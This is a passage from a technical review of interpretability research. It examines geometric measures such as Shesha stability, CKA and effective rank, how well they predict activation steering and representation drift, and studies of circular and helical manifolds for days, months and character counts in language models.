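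By this argument, the spectrum alone isn't enough to infer legibility, though the two could still be correlated among trained networks. Conversely, whitening changes the spectrum but not the linearly readable content.

### Which measures survive

Measures of legibility distinguish trained networks from random ones most clearly when researchers know what the model should represent. In the chess study, Karvonen and colleagues used SAE features to rebuild the board position in new games. Shi, Li and colleagues report a score of 0.85 for the best SAEs on the trained transformer and 0.01 for those on a random one. Linear probes on the trained transformer reached 0.98.

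Even this measure needed a correction. Layer 1 of the trained transformer scored 0.52, although probes found little information about the board there. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, and a feature can predict those positions without tracking the moves. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded those pieces, the score fell to 0.01.

A test that intervenes on a specific task also distinguishes trained SAEs from random controls. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few SAE features could reproduce the effect of copying in activations from a sentence with different names. Shi, Li and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen random decoders did markedly worse on this test than trained ones. The test is stricter than general causal editing because the edits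 must reproduce a known change in the model's behaviour.

Two of the SAEBench metrics used in the whitening experiment are unreliable. Shi, Li and colleagues describe an audit by Chanin (2026) that built a dictionary from the true directions in artificial data and gave it the exact activations of those directions. This dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. The other metric, targeted probe perturbation, can be higher for a random transformer than for a trained one, though the random model's probes start from lower accuracy. Chanin recommends against using either metric, so the gains on them are weak evidence for whitening.

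Whitening's gain of about 5.5 points in sparse probing is harder to judge. It is larger than the 3-point difference between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder in Gemma's layer 12. Because that difference is so small, one-feature probing is a weak test of whether an SAE has learned better directions.

Probes tested on held-out data can still measure decodable structure if researchers subtract the same probe's score on a randomised network and use a control task to check for memorisation. Descriptions are evidence of learned structure only if they also work on other text collections and cover more than a single token. Edits that reproduce a known effect on a specific task are the most reliable of these measures for identifying structure the network uses.

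By this standard, the probe results around the peak in intrinsic dimension are incomplete. Cheng and colleagues checked their probes with random labels but reported accuracy only for trained models. Running the same probes on untrained versions of the models would show how much of the accuracy at the peak depends on training.

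## Geometric stability and the prediction of steering

Rotating a cloud of hidden states preserves every length, angle and distance, so anisotropy, effective rank, the participation ratio and intrinsic dimension don't change. Geometric stability can change, because it depends on how information is distributed across the coordinates. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, January 2026, since revised) proposed a measure of it called Shesha. A follow-up in April 2026 used versions of Shesha to predict which models can be steered and to detect changes inside a model.

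### How Shesha works

Shesha takes a matrix with one row per input, such as the hidden states of many sentences, and needs no labels. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the coordinates at random into two equal halves.
2. Compute the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between every two inputs using only the coordinates in one half, then do the same with the other half.
3. Rank the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest in each half, and correlate the two rankings.
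4. Repeat this for 30 random splits and average the correlations.

Raju uses at most 1,600 inputs, which gives almost 1.3 million pairs in each ranking. A score of 1 means both halves rank the pairs in the same order, and a score near 0 means the order in one half doesn't help predict the order in the other.

The paper gives an example small enough to check by hand, with four inputs and two patterns, u = (1, 1, −1, −1) and v = (1, −1, 1, −1). Pattern u separates the first two inputs from the last two, and v separates the first and third from the second and fourth. The four coordinates are 2u, v, 2u and v, which can be split in half in three ways. Two of the splits give each half one copy of each pattern, so the rankings agree perfectly and the correlation is 1. The third puts both copies of u in one half and both copies of v in the other, and the correlation is −0.5. The stability is the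 average of the three correlations, (1 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5.

Shesha thus measures redundancy. Its score is high when the same information about the inputs appears in many coordinates, so any random half of them contains most of that information.

### From 0.903 to zero by rotation

Researchers often compare two representations of the same inputs with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Let X and Y be the two matrices after centring. The table K = XXᵀ contains the dot product of every two inputs in the first representation, and L = YYᵀ contains the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

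CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

It equals 1 when the tables are the same up to a constant factor. Rotating X means multiplying it by a matrix Q with QQᵀ = I, and

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ,

so CKA between a representation and its rotated copy is always 1.

Shesha can give very different scores to a dataset and a rotated copy of it. Raju simulated 200 inputs, each with random values on five underlying factors, and mixed the factors into 64 coordinates with a little noise. Every coordinate was a different blend of all five factors, so any 32 of them gave roughly the same distances, and stability was 0.903. Raju then rotated the data so that each coordinate lay along a principal direction, which left nearly all the variance in five coordinates. A random split might put three of these in one half and two in the other, so that distances in the two halves depended on unrelated directions.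 Stability fell to −0.008, while CKA stayed at 1.000.

Real representations behave similarly. When Raju rewrote the vectors of four sentence models in terms of their 300 leading principal components, CKA with the original vectors was 0.993, but stability fell from 0.761 to −0.098.

A linear probe can perform equally well after such a rotation, because replacing its weight vector w with Qᵀw gives every input the same score as before. Qᵀw has the same length as w, so this remains true with a penalty on large weights, whereas after whitening it doesn't. The directions in an SAE's dictionary and a steering vector can be rotated in the same way.

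We can also rotate many recent transformers themselves without changing their predictions. These models normalise a hidden state by dividing it by its size and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight. After merging those weights into the next layer's matrices, we can rotate all the hidden states and apply the reverse rotation wherever a layer takes them as input. A model with a stability of 0.9 may have a rotated version with a stability near zero that makes the same predictions and supports the same probes and interventions. High stability therefore can't be necessary for any of the three grades of legibility.

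Low stability may even help a person who reads coordinates one at a time. Suppose one coordinate encodes tense, another encodes grammatical number, a third encodes the language, and no other coordinate carries this information. Each coordinate has a clear meaning, but two random halves of the coordinates contain different properties, so they rank the pairs differently. Blending all the properties into every coordinate would raise stability but make individual coordinates much harder to interpret.

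High stability isn't sufficient for legibility either because, like the other statistics, it survives the shuffling of rows that reduces probes to chance.

### Stability and transfer in 170 vision models

To see how stability relates to usefulness, Raju measured it in 170 pretrained vision models from 36 families, on six image datasets. Raju used the LogME score to estimate how well each model's representations would transfer to a dataset. LogME approximates how well a linear probe would do, without having to train the probe.

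DINOv2, a family of image transformers trained without labels, had strong transfer but low stability. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Flowers-102, it ranked first or second of the 36 families in transfer and last or second to last in stability. Its stability was in the bottom quarter on five of the six datasets, but on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it was among the four most stable families, scoring 0.95. Its successor, DINOv3, had higher average stability (0.72 compared with 0.49) but lower average transfer.

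DINOv2 transfers well without being stable, but this isn't evidence of a general trade-off. Across the other 35 families, stability and transfer had a weak positive correlation (0.21) that wasn't statistically significant.

Low effective dimension doesn't explain DINOv2's low stability. On CIFAR-10, DINOv2 had the highest participation ratio of any family, about 99 compared with an average of 52. Across the 170 models, stability tended to be lower when the participation ratio was higher (an average rank correlation of −0.36 over the six datasets), and higher when the top direction held more of the variance (0.39). High participation ratio and high stability would therefore often conflict as criteria for a good representation.

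### Probes on half the coordinates

Stability should matter most to analyses that use only some of the coordinates. Raju tested this by training linear probes on 100 random halves of each model's coordinates and computing the standard deviation of their accuracy. If stability makes such analyses more reliable, it should correlate negatively with this standard deviation.

| Dataset | Correlation of stability with probe variability | After controlling for LogME |
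|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | −0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.34 | −0.51 |
| Textures (DTD) | −0.41 | −0.37 |
| EuroSAT | −0.69 | −0.45 |
| Oxford Pets | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| Flowers-102 | +0.38 | +0.09 |

Before Raju controlled for LogME, the correlation between geometric stability and probe variability varied widely and was positive rather than negative on Flowers-102. LogME indicates how well the representation matches the task, and a good match also makes probes less variable. With LogME controlled for, more stable models had less variable probes on five of the six datasets, and the positive correlation on Flowers-102 was no longer significant. LogME was the stronger predictor, and its correlation with probe variability was between −0.51 and −0.94 when stability was held constant.

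On Flowers-102, the clearest counterexample, DINOv2 had the lowest stability of all 36 families and also the least variable probes. This may be partly a ceiling effect, because probes that classify nearly everything correctly have little room to vary. When Raju controlled for average probe accuracy instead of LogME, the association remained on four datasets but was not significant on Flowers-102 or Oxford Pets.

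The differences in probe accuracy are also small. In the three DINO generations, the standard deviation ranged from 0.05 to about 1 percentage point, so even with an unstable representation it hardly mattered which half of the coordinates the probe used. Most researchers give their probes all the coordinates, which removes this source of variation. Raju limits the claim about interpretability to probes on coordinate subsets and says the results imply nothing about steering.

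### Steering, scored by a probe

The follow-up, *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026), tests steering directly in sentence embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, its embedding. One test used 69 models and artificial sentences with positive or negative sentiment. Two further tests used 35 models, one on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, and the other on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

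Raju computed each model's geometric measures on one set of sentences and scored steering on another. To score it, Raju trained a linear probe to read the label from the embeddings and took the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, as the steering direction ŵ. Each embedding e then became

e + αŵ, with α between −2 and 2,

and the steering score was the largest fall in the same probe's accuracy. A model counts as steerable if moving its embeddings along the probe's direction makes the probe misclassify many sentences. No model generates text in this test, and no later layer processes the altered vector.

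Besides the original Shesha, Raju tested a version that uses labels. It assigns each pair of sentences an ideal distance, which is 0 if they share a label and a fixed larger value otherwise. The score is the rank correlation between these ideal distances and the cosine distances between the embeddings. The table below gives each measure's rank correlation with the steering score. The Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score are standard measures of how well classes separate.

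| Measure | Artificial sentences | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shesha with labels | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Silhouette score | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Shesha without labels | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Anisotropy | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Shesha predicts the score almost perfectly when it uses labels. Without them, it succeeds only on the artificial sentences, where sentiment is one of the few things that vary. In real text, most of the distance between two sentences comes from other differences, and a model can represent those very consistently without separating sentences by sentiment. Anisotropy predicts the score better than unlabelled Shesha on both real datasets, but still poorly.

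Raju also gives 0.35 as the unlabelled result on MNLI and describes it as not significant. With 35 models, a correlation of 0.35 would be significant at the 5% level, as the 0.34 for anisotropy is, so 0.22 is more likely to be the correct figure. The artificial test is weakened by drawing its 1,000 sentences from only 512 distinct ones, so the set for measuring geometry and the set for scoring steering can share sentences.

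### Does the labelled version restate class separation?

In its formula, the labelled version is a measure of class separation. It doesn't divide the coordinates or perturb the embeddings, so "stability" is a misleading name for it. With two equally common classes and many sentences, the rank correlation reduces to

√3 · (P − ½),

where P is the probability that two sentences with different labels are farther apart than two with the same label. The average labelled score was 0.60 on the artificial sentences and 0.23 on SST-2, which correspond to probabilities of about 85% and 63%. For the three classes of MNLI the factor is about 1.63 instead of √3, and the average score of 0.02 corresponds to 51%, barely above chance.

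The steering score also depends on class separation. Adding αŵ to an embedding changes the probe's output from w·e + b to

w·e + b + α|w|.

Steering moves every sentence's output by the same amount, so it has the same effect as moving the probe's decision threshold. If the embeddings have length 1, α = 2 is enough to push every sentence to the same side of any boundary that passes between them. With two equally common classes, accuracy then falls to 50%, and the steering score is the original accuracy minus 50 points, so a probe that starts at 90% gets a score of 40. In that case, a near-perfect correlation between steering score and class separation would be unsurprising.

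Raju answers this objection with partial correlations. After controlling for both the Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score, the labelled version still correlated with steering at 0.67 on the artificial sentences, 0.76 on SST-2 and 0.62 on MNLI. The unlabelled version's correlation was at most 0.10. Raju concludes that separation may be necessary for steering but that stability ensures control.

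The partial correlations show only that labelled Shesha contains information about the steering score that the other two measures miss. A third measure of class separation could easily add such information, because each measure summarises separation differently. For example, the Fisher discriminant compares variances, while Shesha compares the ranks of distances. The most important missing control is the probe's accuracy before steering, which is the starting point for the score.

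Raju reports that models designed for search often classified well but responded weakly to steering, so initial accuracy can't fully explain the response to steering. Embedding scale might explain these cases. If one model's embeddings are ten times as long as another's, a step of length 2 moves them a tenth as far relative to the distances between sentences, and fewer cross the boundary. Cosine distances ignore length, so no version of Shesha would detect this. Rescaling all the embeddings to the same average length and controlling for initial accuracy would show how much of the partial correlation remains.

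The steering directions lowered accuracy 10.8 times as much as random directions of the same length on the artificial sentences and 2.7 times as much on SST-2, but only 1.3 times as much on MNLI. The near-perfect correlation on MNLI is therefore with an effect that is mostly not specific to the steering direction. Raju alone wrote both papers on Shesha, so independent replication would be especially useful for this result.

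### Steering measured in the model's output

Better evidence that class separation predicts steering in language models comes from *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026). They steered six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety, and measured the effect on the models' preference between two answers. The steering vector μ was the average hidden state for the wanted answers minus the average for the unwanted ones. They defined steerability as how quickly the preference shifted towards the wanted answer as they added more of μ.

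Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

|μ|² / (s₊² + s₋²),

where s₊² and s₋² are the total variances of the hidden states within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in the six models. It stayed at 0.74 in the pooled data whether they controlled for the layer or for the dataset.

Intrinsic dimension, computed for the differences between paired hidden states, did much worse. Its correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.39 and fell to 0.07 in the pooled data after controlling for layer. Again, a measure of shape that did not use the labels was a poor substitute for measuring how far apart the labelled groups were.

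Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that separation matters because it shows whether μ points in the right direction. In artificial data with a known true direction, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between μ and that direction. They stress that this evidence is correlational. They did not test Shesha. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) similarly found, using 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat, that steering was more reliable when the two groups of hidden states separated well along the steering direction. Braun attributes failures to behaviours that a single direction represents poorly.

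Geometry can also help predict how much one must amplify an SAE feature to produce a fixed change in behaviour. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) compared the amplification needed with how crowded the feature's direction is within the dictionary, a property that also helps predict which features recur between training runs. More crowded features tended to need less amplification. Among the features that responded, the rank correlation between crowding and required amplification was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, between −0.29 and −0.51 at layers 20 and 22 of Gemma 2 2B, and only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

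These correlations have clear limits:

- The study covers one kind of behaviour, refusal, and an automatic scorer that recognised only 57.5% of refusals in a check.
- In Gemma, crowding predicted little at the deepest layer tested in the 2B model. At layer 36 of the 9B model, the correlation was −0.33, but 46% of the features never reached the required effect.
- In Qwen3 8B, the correlation was about 0.01 among features that responded, and crowded features were more likely not to respond at all, the opposite of what the Gemma results would suggest.
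- Crowding helps to rank features but hardly predicts the amount of amplification. A regression on crowding and two other measures explained at most 7% of the variation in held-out features.

Crowding is a property of the SAE's dictionary, so even the strongest of these correlations doesn't link steering to the stability of the hidden states.

### Detecting drift, with a different formula

Although unlabelled Shesha failed to predict steering on real text, Raju recommends it for monitoring a model after release, when labels may not be available. The aim is to detect drift, a change in the model's representations, before performance suffers. But the drift score isn't the statistic that splits the coordinates. It is

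1 − (rank correlation between the distances before and the distances after),

and it uses all the coordinates both times. It therefore measures whether two representations are similar, as CKA does, and not whether either one is stable.

A rotation leaves every cosine distance between full vectors unchanged, so the drift score can't detect it. This undermines Raju's argument that Shesha detects changes that CKA misses because Shesha, unlike CKA, responds to rotations. The revised version of *Geometric Stability* makes the same point about comparing full tables of cosine distances.

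Raju compared 23 pairs of models, nearly all of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The average drift was 25.1% by the Shesha formula and 12.9% by CKA (1 minus the similarity), and the gap was largest for Llama, at 34.0% and 6.5%. The two formulas use different scales, so the higher Shesha average doesn't mean twice as much change. Raju applied a chat template wherever a model had one, so the two models in a pair could receive differently formatted text, which may account for some of the drift.

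Pythia-1B and Pythia-1B-deduped form an accidental control pair. Both are base models without instruction tuning, trained separately on two versions of the same text. Their drift was 10.6%, the second lowest of all the pairs and well below the 34.9% between the two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Since two separately trained models can have a low score, a given percentage is hard to interpret.

The three scores tracked lost accuracy almost equally well. When Raju added increasing noise to the embeddings of 26 models, the correlation between drift and lost accuracy on SST-2 was 0.93 for Shesha, 0.94 for CKA and 0.94 for Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after rotating one set of embeddings to fit the other as closely as possible. Raju then set an alarm at 5% drift for each score. Shesha's alarm went off before CKA's in 19 of the 26 models and tied with it in the other seven.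 But Shesha's drift percentages are higher at the same amount of noise, so its alarm is bound to go off earlier at a shared threshold. Lowering CKA's threshold to about 4% would remove most of this advantage.

False alarms depend on the threshold in the same way. Raju made small random changes to the models' weights and counted an alarm as false if accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. Procrustes distance gave false alarms in 44% of such cases. Shesha did no better than CKA, at 7.3% each. Elsewhere in the paper the rates are 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha, which is also about a sixfold difference.

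The area under the curve gives a fairer comparison because it covers all possible thresholds. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing, and it was 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. At a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, Shesha detected 90.2% of the real damage and Procrustes detected 85.4%. All three measures can detect that a model has changed, but not what changed or whether anyone could read the affected structure before or after.

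### An experiment on stability and readability

Agreement between coordinate subsets is a different property from readability, because the rotation completely changes the agreement without affecting readability, at least for methods that use all the coordinates. The two could still occur together in trained models, because training doesn't choose the coordinates at random. Some of its steps, such as multiplying each coordinate by its own learned weight, treat coordinates separately, and the same pressures might make information both redundant and easy to name.

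Training can change stability. Raju trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a method that favours weights that still perform well when changed slightly. Average stability rose from 0.81 to 0.87, while accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.6%. Nobody has yet tested whether such a change affects what people can read from a language model.

To find out, researchers could train three groups of small language models on the same text. They would raise stability in one group with this method and in another by penalizing disagreement between random halves of the coordinates. In the third, they would use a penalty that lowers stability. They would keep only models that predict text equally well. People who don't know which group a model belongs to would then name its SAE features and predict how adding each one changes the model's output. The researchers would also run probes for a fixed list of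 properties on every model, controlling for how well separated each property's classes are.

Each model would also need a rotated copy, with its weights adjusted to keep its predictions the same. Since the two models compute the same thing, any difference in their SAE results would come from how SAEs are trained. If the more stable models were easier to read regardless of how the researchers had raised their stability, stability would be a useful sign of legibility. But if the unstable copies were still legible, the cause would have to be something else that training had changed along with stability.

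## A counting computation read from a curved set of hidden states

Geometry can also help explain how a model computes something, if researchers know which property to look at. In the clearest examples, a property varies along a circle or curve inside a small subspace, and the model uses the position on that curve to calculate.

### Circles for days and months

A single direction suits a property that runs from low to high, but it suits the days of the week less well, because Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation of its plane splits it into two independent quantities or into two features that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal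 position limits its vertical position to at most two values.

Their search needed no labels. They grouped the dictionary directions of SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, putting together directions with high cosine similarity. They rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time and examined the shape of the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in the states rebuilt from one group, and other groups gave similar circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral, they found circles for days and months.

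A model that represents days or months in a circle may not be able to calculate with it. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", GPT-2 correctly answered 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. Mistral got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

To test whether these two larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to place day number α at the point

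(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

They then moved a token's hidden state to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, when they moved the point inside or outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

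Editing the circle also worked in the plane that the SAE search found. At layer 8 of Mistral, these edits put the new answer's score ahead of the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for edits in the probe's plane. At layer 6, edits in the SAE plane from layer 8 gave a lead of 2.32, while edits in the layer 8 probe's plane had almost no effect.

### What the month circle doesn't reveal

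Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B calculates the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does not use the obvious method for a circle of months, which is to rotate the circle by half a turn.

They showed this by copying part of the hidden state from one prompt to another. When they copied from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers in the addition prompt.

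The addition takes place in layer 18, at the last token of the question. Probes at that token couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18 they instead found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic. Just 28 neurons in that layer's feed-forward network did most of the computation, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

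These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, because the circle at the month's own token can still supply one of the numbers to be added. But a researcher who inferred from that circle how Llama 3.1 8B calculates the answer would have been wrong.

### A count that bends through six dimensions

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced a longer calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their employer, Anthropic. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, and here the curves represent character counts. The model had to predict line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width, which is hard because it receives tokens of varying length and no direct information about the page layout.

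In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines are limited to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the line must break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. The model therefore has to combine the current character count, the line width and the length of a word it hasn't yet produced.

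For a systematic test, they removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and reinserted them at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Claude adapted to every width and predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the hidden states represent the character count along a curve, even though a linear probe after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the count's variation. They averaged the layer 2 hidden states of all tokens with the same count, giving one point for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these points, and in the first three, the points formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, since the count alone determines the position on it, but it bends through about six dimensions.

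A crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers at once, gave a second description of the same curve. Ten of its 10 million features responded to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts. Rebuilding the 150 averages from these ten features alone closely reproduced the curve.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses it. Deleting the subspace that contains the curve had a large effect on predictions only when the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues then changed the count in the aluminum example. If μ₄₂ is the average hidden state for a count of 42 and μ_c is the average for another count c, the edit is

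h → h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

This edit changed whether Claude broke the line, even though it was limited to the six-dimensional subspace at the last two tokens in three early layers.

### Comparing two numbers by rotation

The hidden states at line breaks represent the width of the previous line along a similar curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current count. To do so, a head needs a query and a key whose dot product is high when the current line is nearly full.

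A simplified version with circles shows how it can get one. Suppose each extra character turns a point by an angle θ, so that a count of i lies at angle iθ and a width of k lies at angle kθ. If the head turns the count forward by a further εθ, the dot product becomes

cos((k − i − ε)θ).

The dot product is highest when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If both numbers lay along a single line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, so it would keep growing with either number and would not peak at a particular difference.

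A single circle distinguishes nearby counts poorly. If a full turn takes 150 characters, the score falls by only 2% when the count is five characters away from the best match. Adding two circles of the same size that turn two and three times as fast, for six dimensions in all, increases the drop to 10%. Claude's curve is only approximately a sum of circles. Gurnee and colleagues found that circular components explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as possible.

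Packing many distinguishable points into few dimensions also makes the curve ripple. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, but as the counts get further apart, the cosine between their vectors becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by simulating 100 points in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled all the others.

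Claude uses several boundary heads with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but the combined output of three heads distinguishes the two cases. This combined output forms a curve for the number of characters remaining, with 92% of its variance in two dimensions. Interventions on this second subspace also changed the predicted line breaks.

### From characters remaining to a line break

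The model must break the line if the next word is longer than the remaining space. About 90% of the way through its layers, Claude represents these two lengths in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Let aᵢ be the average vector for i characters remaining and bⱼ the average vector for a next word of length j. The aᵢ and the bⱼ each trace a curve that bends only moderately, so the sums aᵢ + bⱼ form a rough grid, and a flat boundary can separate the pairs with j > i from the rest.

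When Gurnee and colleagues applied this boundary to real text, it distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an area under the curve of 0.91. Some errors arose because Claude predicted the wrong next word. Consistent with this result, some late dictionary features were active only when the next word wouldn't fit, and others suppressed the break when the word just fit.

They also traced how the model builds the count. The token embeddings already contain each token's length. In the first layer, several attention heads use the last line break as an attention sink for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved. Five of these heads together explained 93% of the variation in the count, and 11 heads from the first two layers explained 97%.

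Knowing how these heads work made it possible to disrupt them. Some also attend to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminum example without changing the line's length drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Among 180 two-character strings, most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that caused substantial disruption were related to code or separators. Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break also tended to change the prediction more.

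Gurnee and colleagues' explanation is still incomplete. They don't know how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines, and the flat boundary doesn't explain how Claude handles words made of several tokens. But they did much more than decode a count with a probe, because they named each main quantity, located it and changed the output by editing it.

### Sharpening the curve in Llama

Similar curves appear in models other than Claude. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar helix at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. Three principal components explained 96.8% of the variance among the average hidden states for each count. Deleting these components sharply increased line-breaking errors, while deleting a random three-dimensional subspace made no difference. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen,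 2026) reports the same geometric arrangement in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, where it helps the model write sentences of a fixed length.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether a neater helix leads to better line breaks. They trained one version of the model to predict the breaks and another only to move its hidden states closer to an ideal helix.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
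|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained to predict line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained to match the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, although this version never received a correct line break as a training target. But the version with the lowest error had a helix only slightly neater than the original model's. When Todd and colleagues copied the helix coordinates from either trained version into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9.

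Most of the improvement therefore came from other changes during training. The helix is necessary for accurate line breaking in the original model, but its neatness doesn't determine how well the model performs.

### One curve, many SAE features

An SAE may reconstruct a property that lies on a curve well without revealing the curve. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. An SAE can represent them perfectly with seven features, one for each day, and a total activation of 1 per token. Three directions 120 degrees apart could also reconstruct every day, but a point halfway between two directions would need an activation of 1 on both, for a total of 2. An activation penalty therefore favours the seven separate features. A person could accurately label each feature with its day without noticing the circle.

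*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a curve or surface. In capture, a small fixed group of features reconstructs the whole shape. In shattering, separate features cover separate regions. In dilution, many partly redundant features overlap, and no small group can reconstruct the whole shape.

The first experiment tested SAEs on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features per input. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

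They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and collected text that varied in one property, such as the day, colour, temperature or year. For each property, they added SAE features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Reconstruction kept improving long after the number of features exceeded the dimension of the subspace containing the shape, so the SAEs were in the diluted regime. When the property was the year, some features responded to the final digit, so they were active once a decade, while others responded to a particular decade.

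Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features, since two SAEs can divide the same curve at different points. That would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features lie in reproducible subspaces. But the division isn't always arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character-count curve in very similar ways.

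To find which features belong to the same shape, Engels and colleagues grouped them by the cosine similarity of their directions, but features for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that gives each pair of features a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two are active together more often than the other features would predict, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Either sign can indicate that the two features belong to the same shape.

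These couplings correctly grouped features for colours, days and temperature, while cosine similarity did not, but the test used only three features for each property. The method also revealed a previously unknown group when applied to the whole dictionary, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method a workaround because features that respond to several properties make the groups unreliable.

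Describing features one at a time can also leave out what they do. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found SAE features that track position in a line in open models, but the automatic descriptions of these features often left out their role in counting.

### Labelled points and whole-layer statistics

To find the character-count curve, Gurnee and colleagues sorted hidden states by character count, averaged away most other differences, isolated a small subspace and edited it. A whole-layer statistic such as effective rank involves none of these steps, because it pools all tokens and directions.

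A calculation can therefore depend on a small curve that barely affects the effective rank. Suppose hidden states vary equally in 1,000 directions, and six of them carry the character count. Deleting those six lowers the effective rank only from 1,000 to 994. Intrinsic dimension is hardly more sensitive, because a count that varies independently of everything else would add only about 1 to an estimate that is often in the tens.

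The same statistics are more informative once labels have isolated the property. If six components hold 95% of the variance among Claude's 150 averages, the effective rank of those averages, computed from squared singular values, is at most about 9 out of a possible 149. This low rank still needs a control, because averages for randomly assigned labels would also have a low effective rank if a few directions dominated all the hidden states. The stronger evidence is that the counts lie in order along the curve and that editing them changes the line breaks.

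Researchers can sometimes isolate a subspace without labels. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how irreducible they were, using only the shape of each group's points. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, but combining the same scores another way moved months down to 105th. The researchers had already found the three circles by eye, so the rankings were a check on the scores. They still suggest that an unlabelled measure of shape can be useful if researchers apply it to small groups of features instead of a whole layer.

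None of these studies reports testing whether effective rank or intrinsic dimension could have pointed to the character-count curve before it was found. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and interventions but made little progress, partly because they hadn't realised that the model represents line width separately from the current count. They learned what to look for from dictionary features, and they call for unsupervised methods for detecting such curves.

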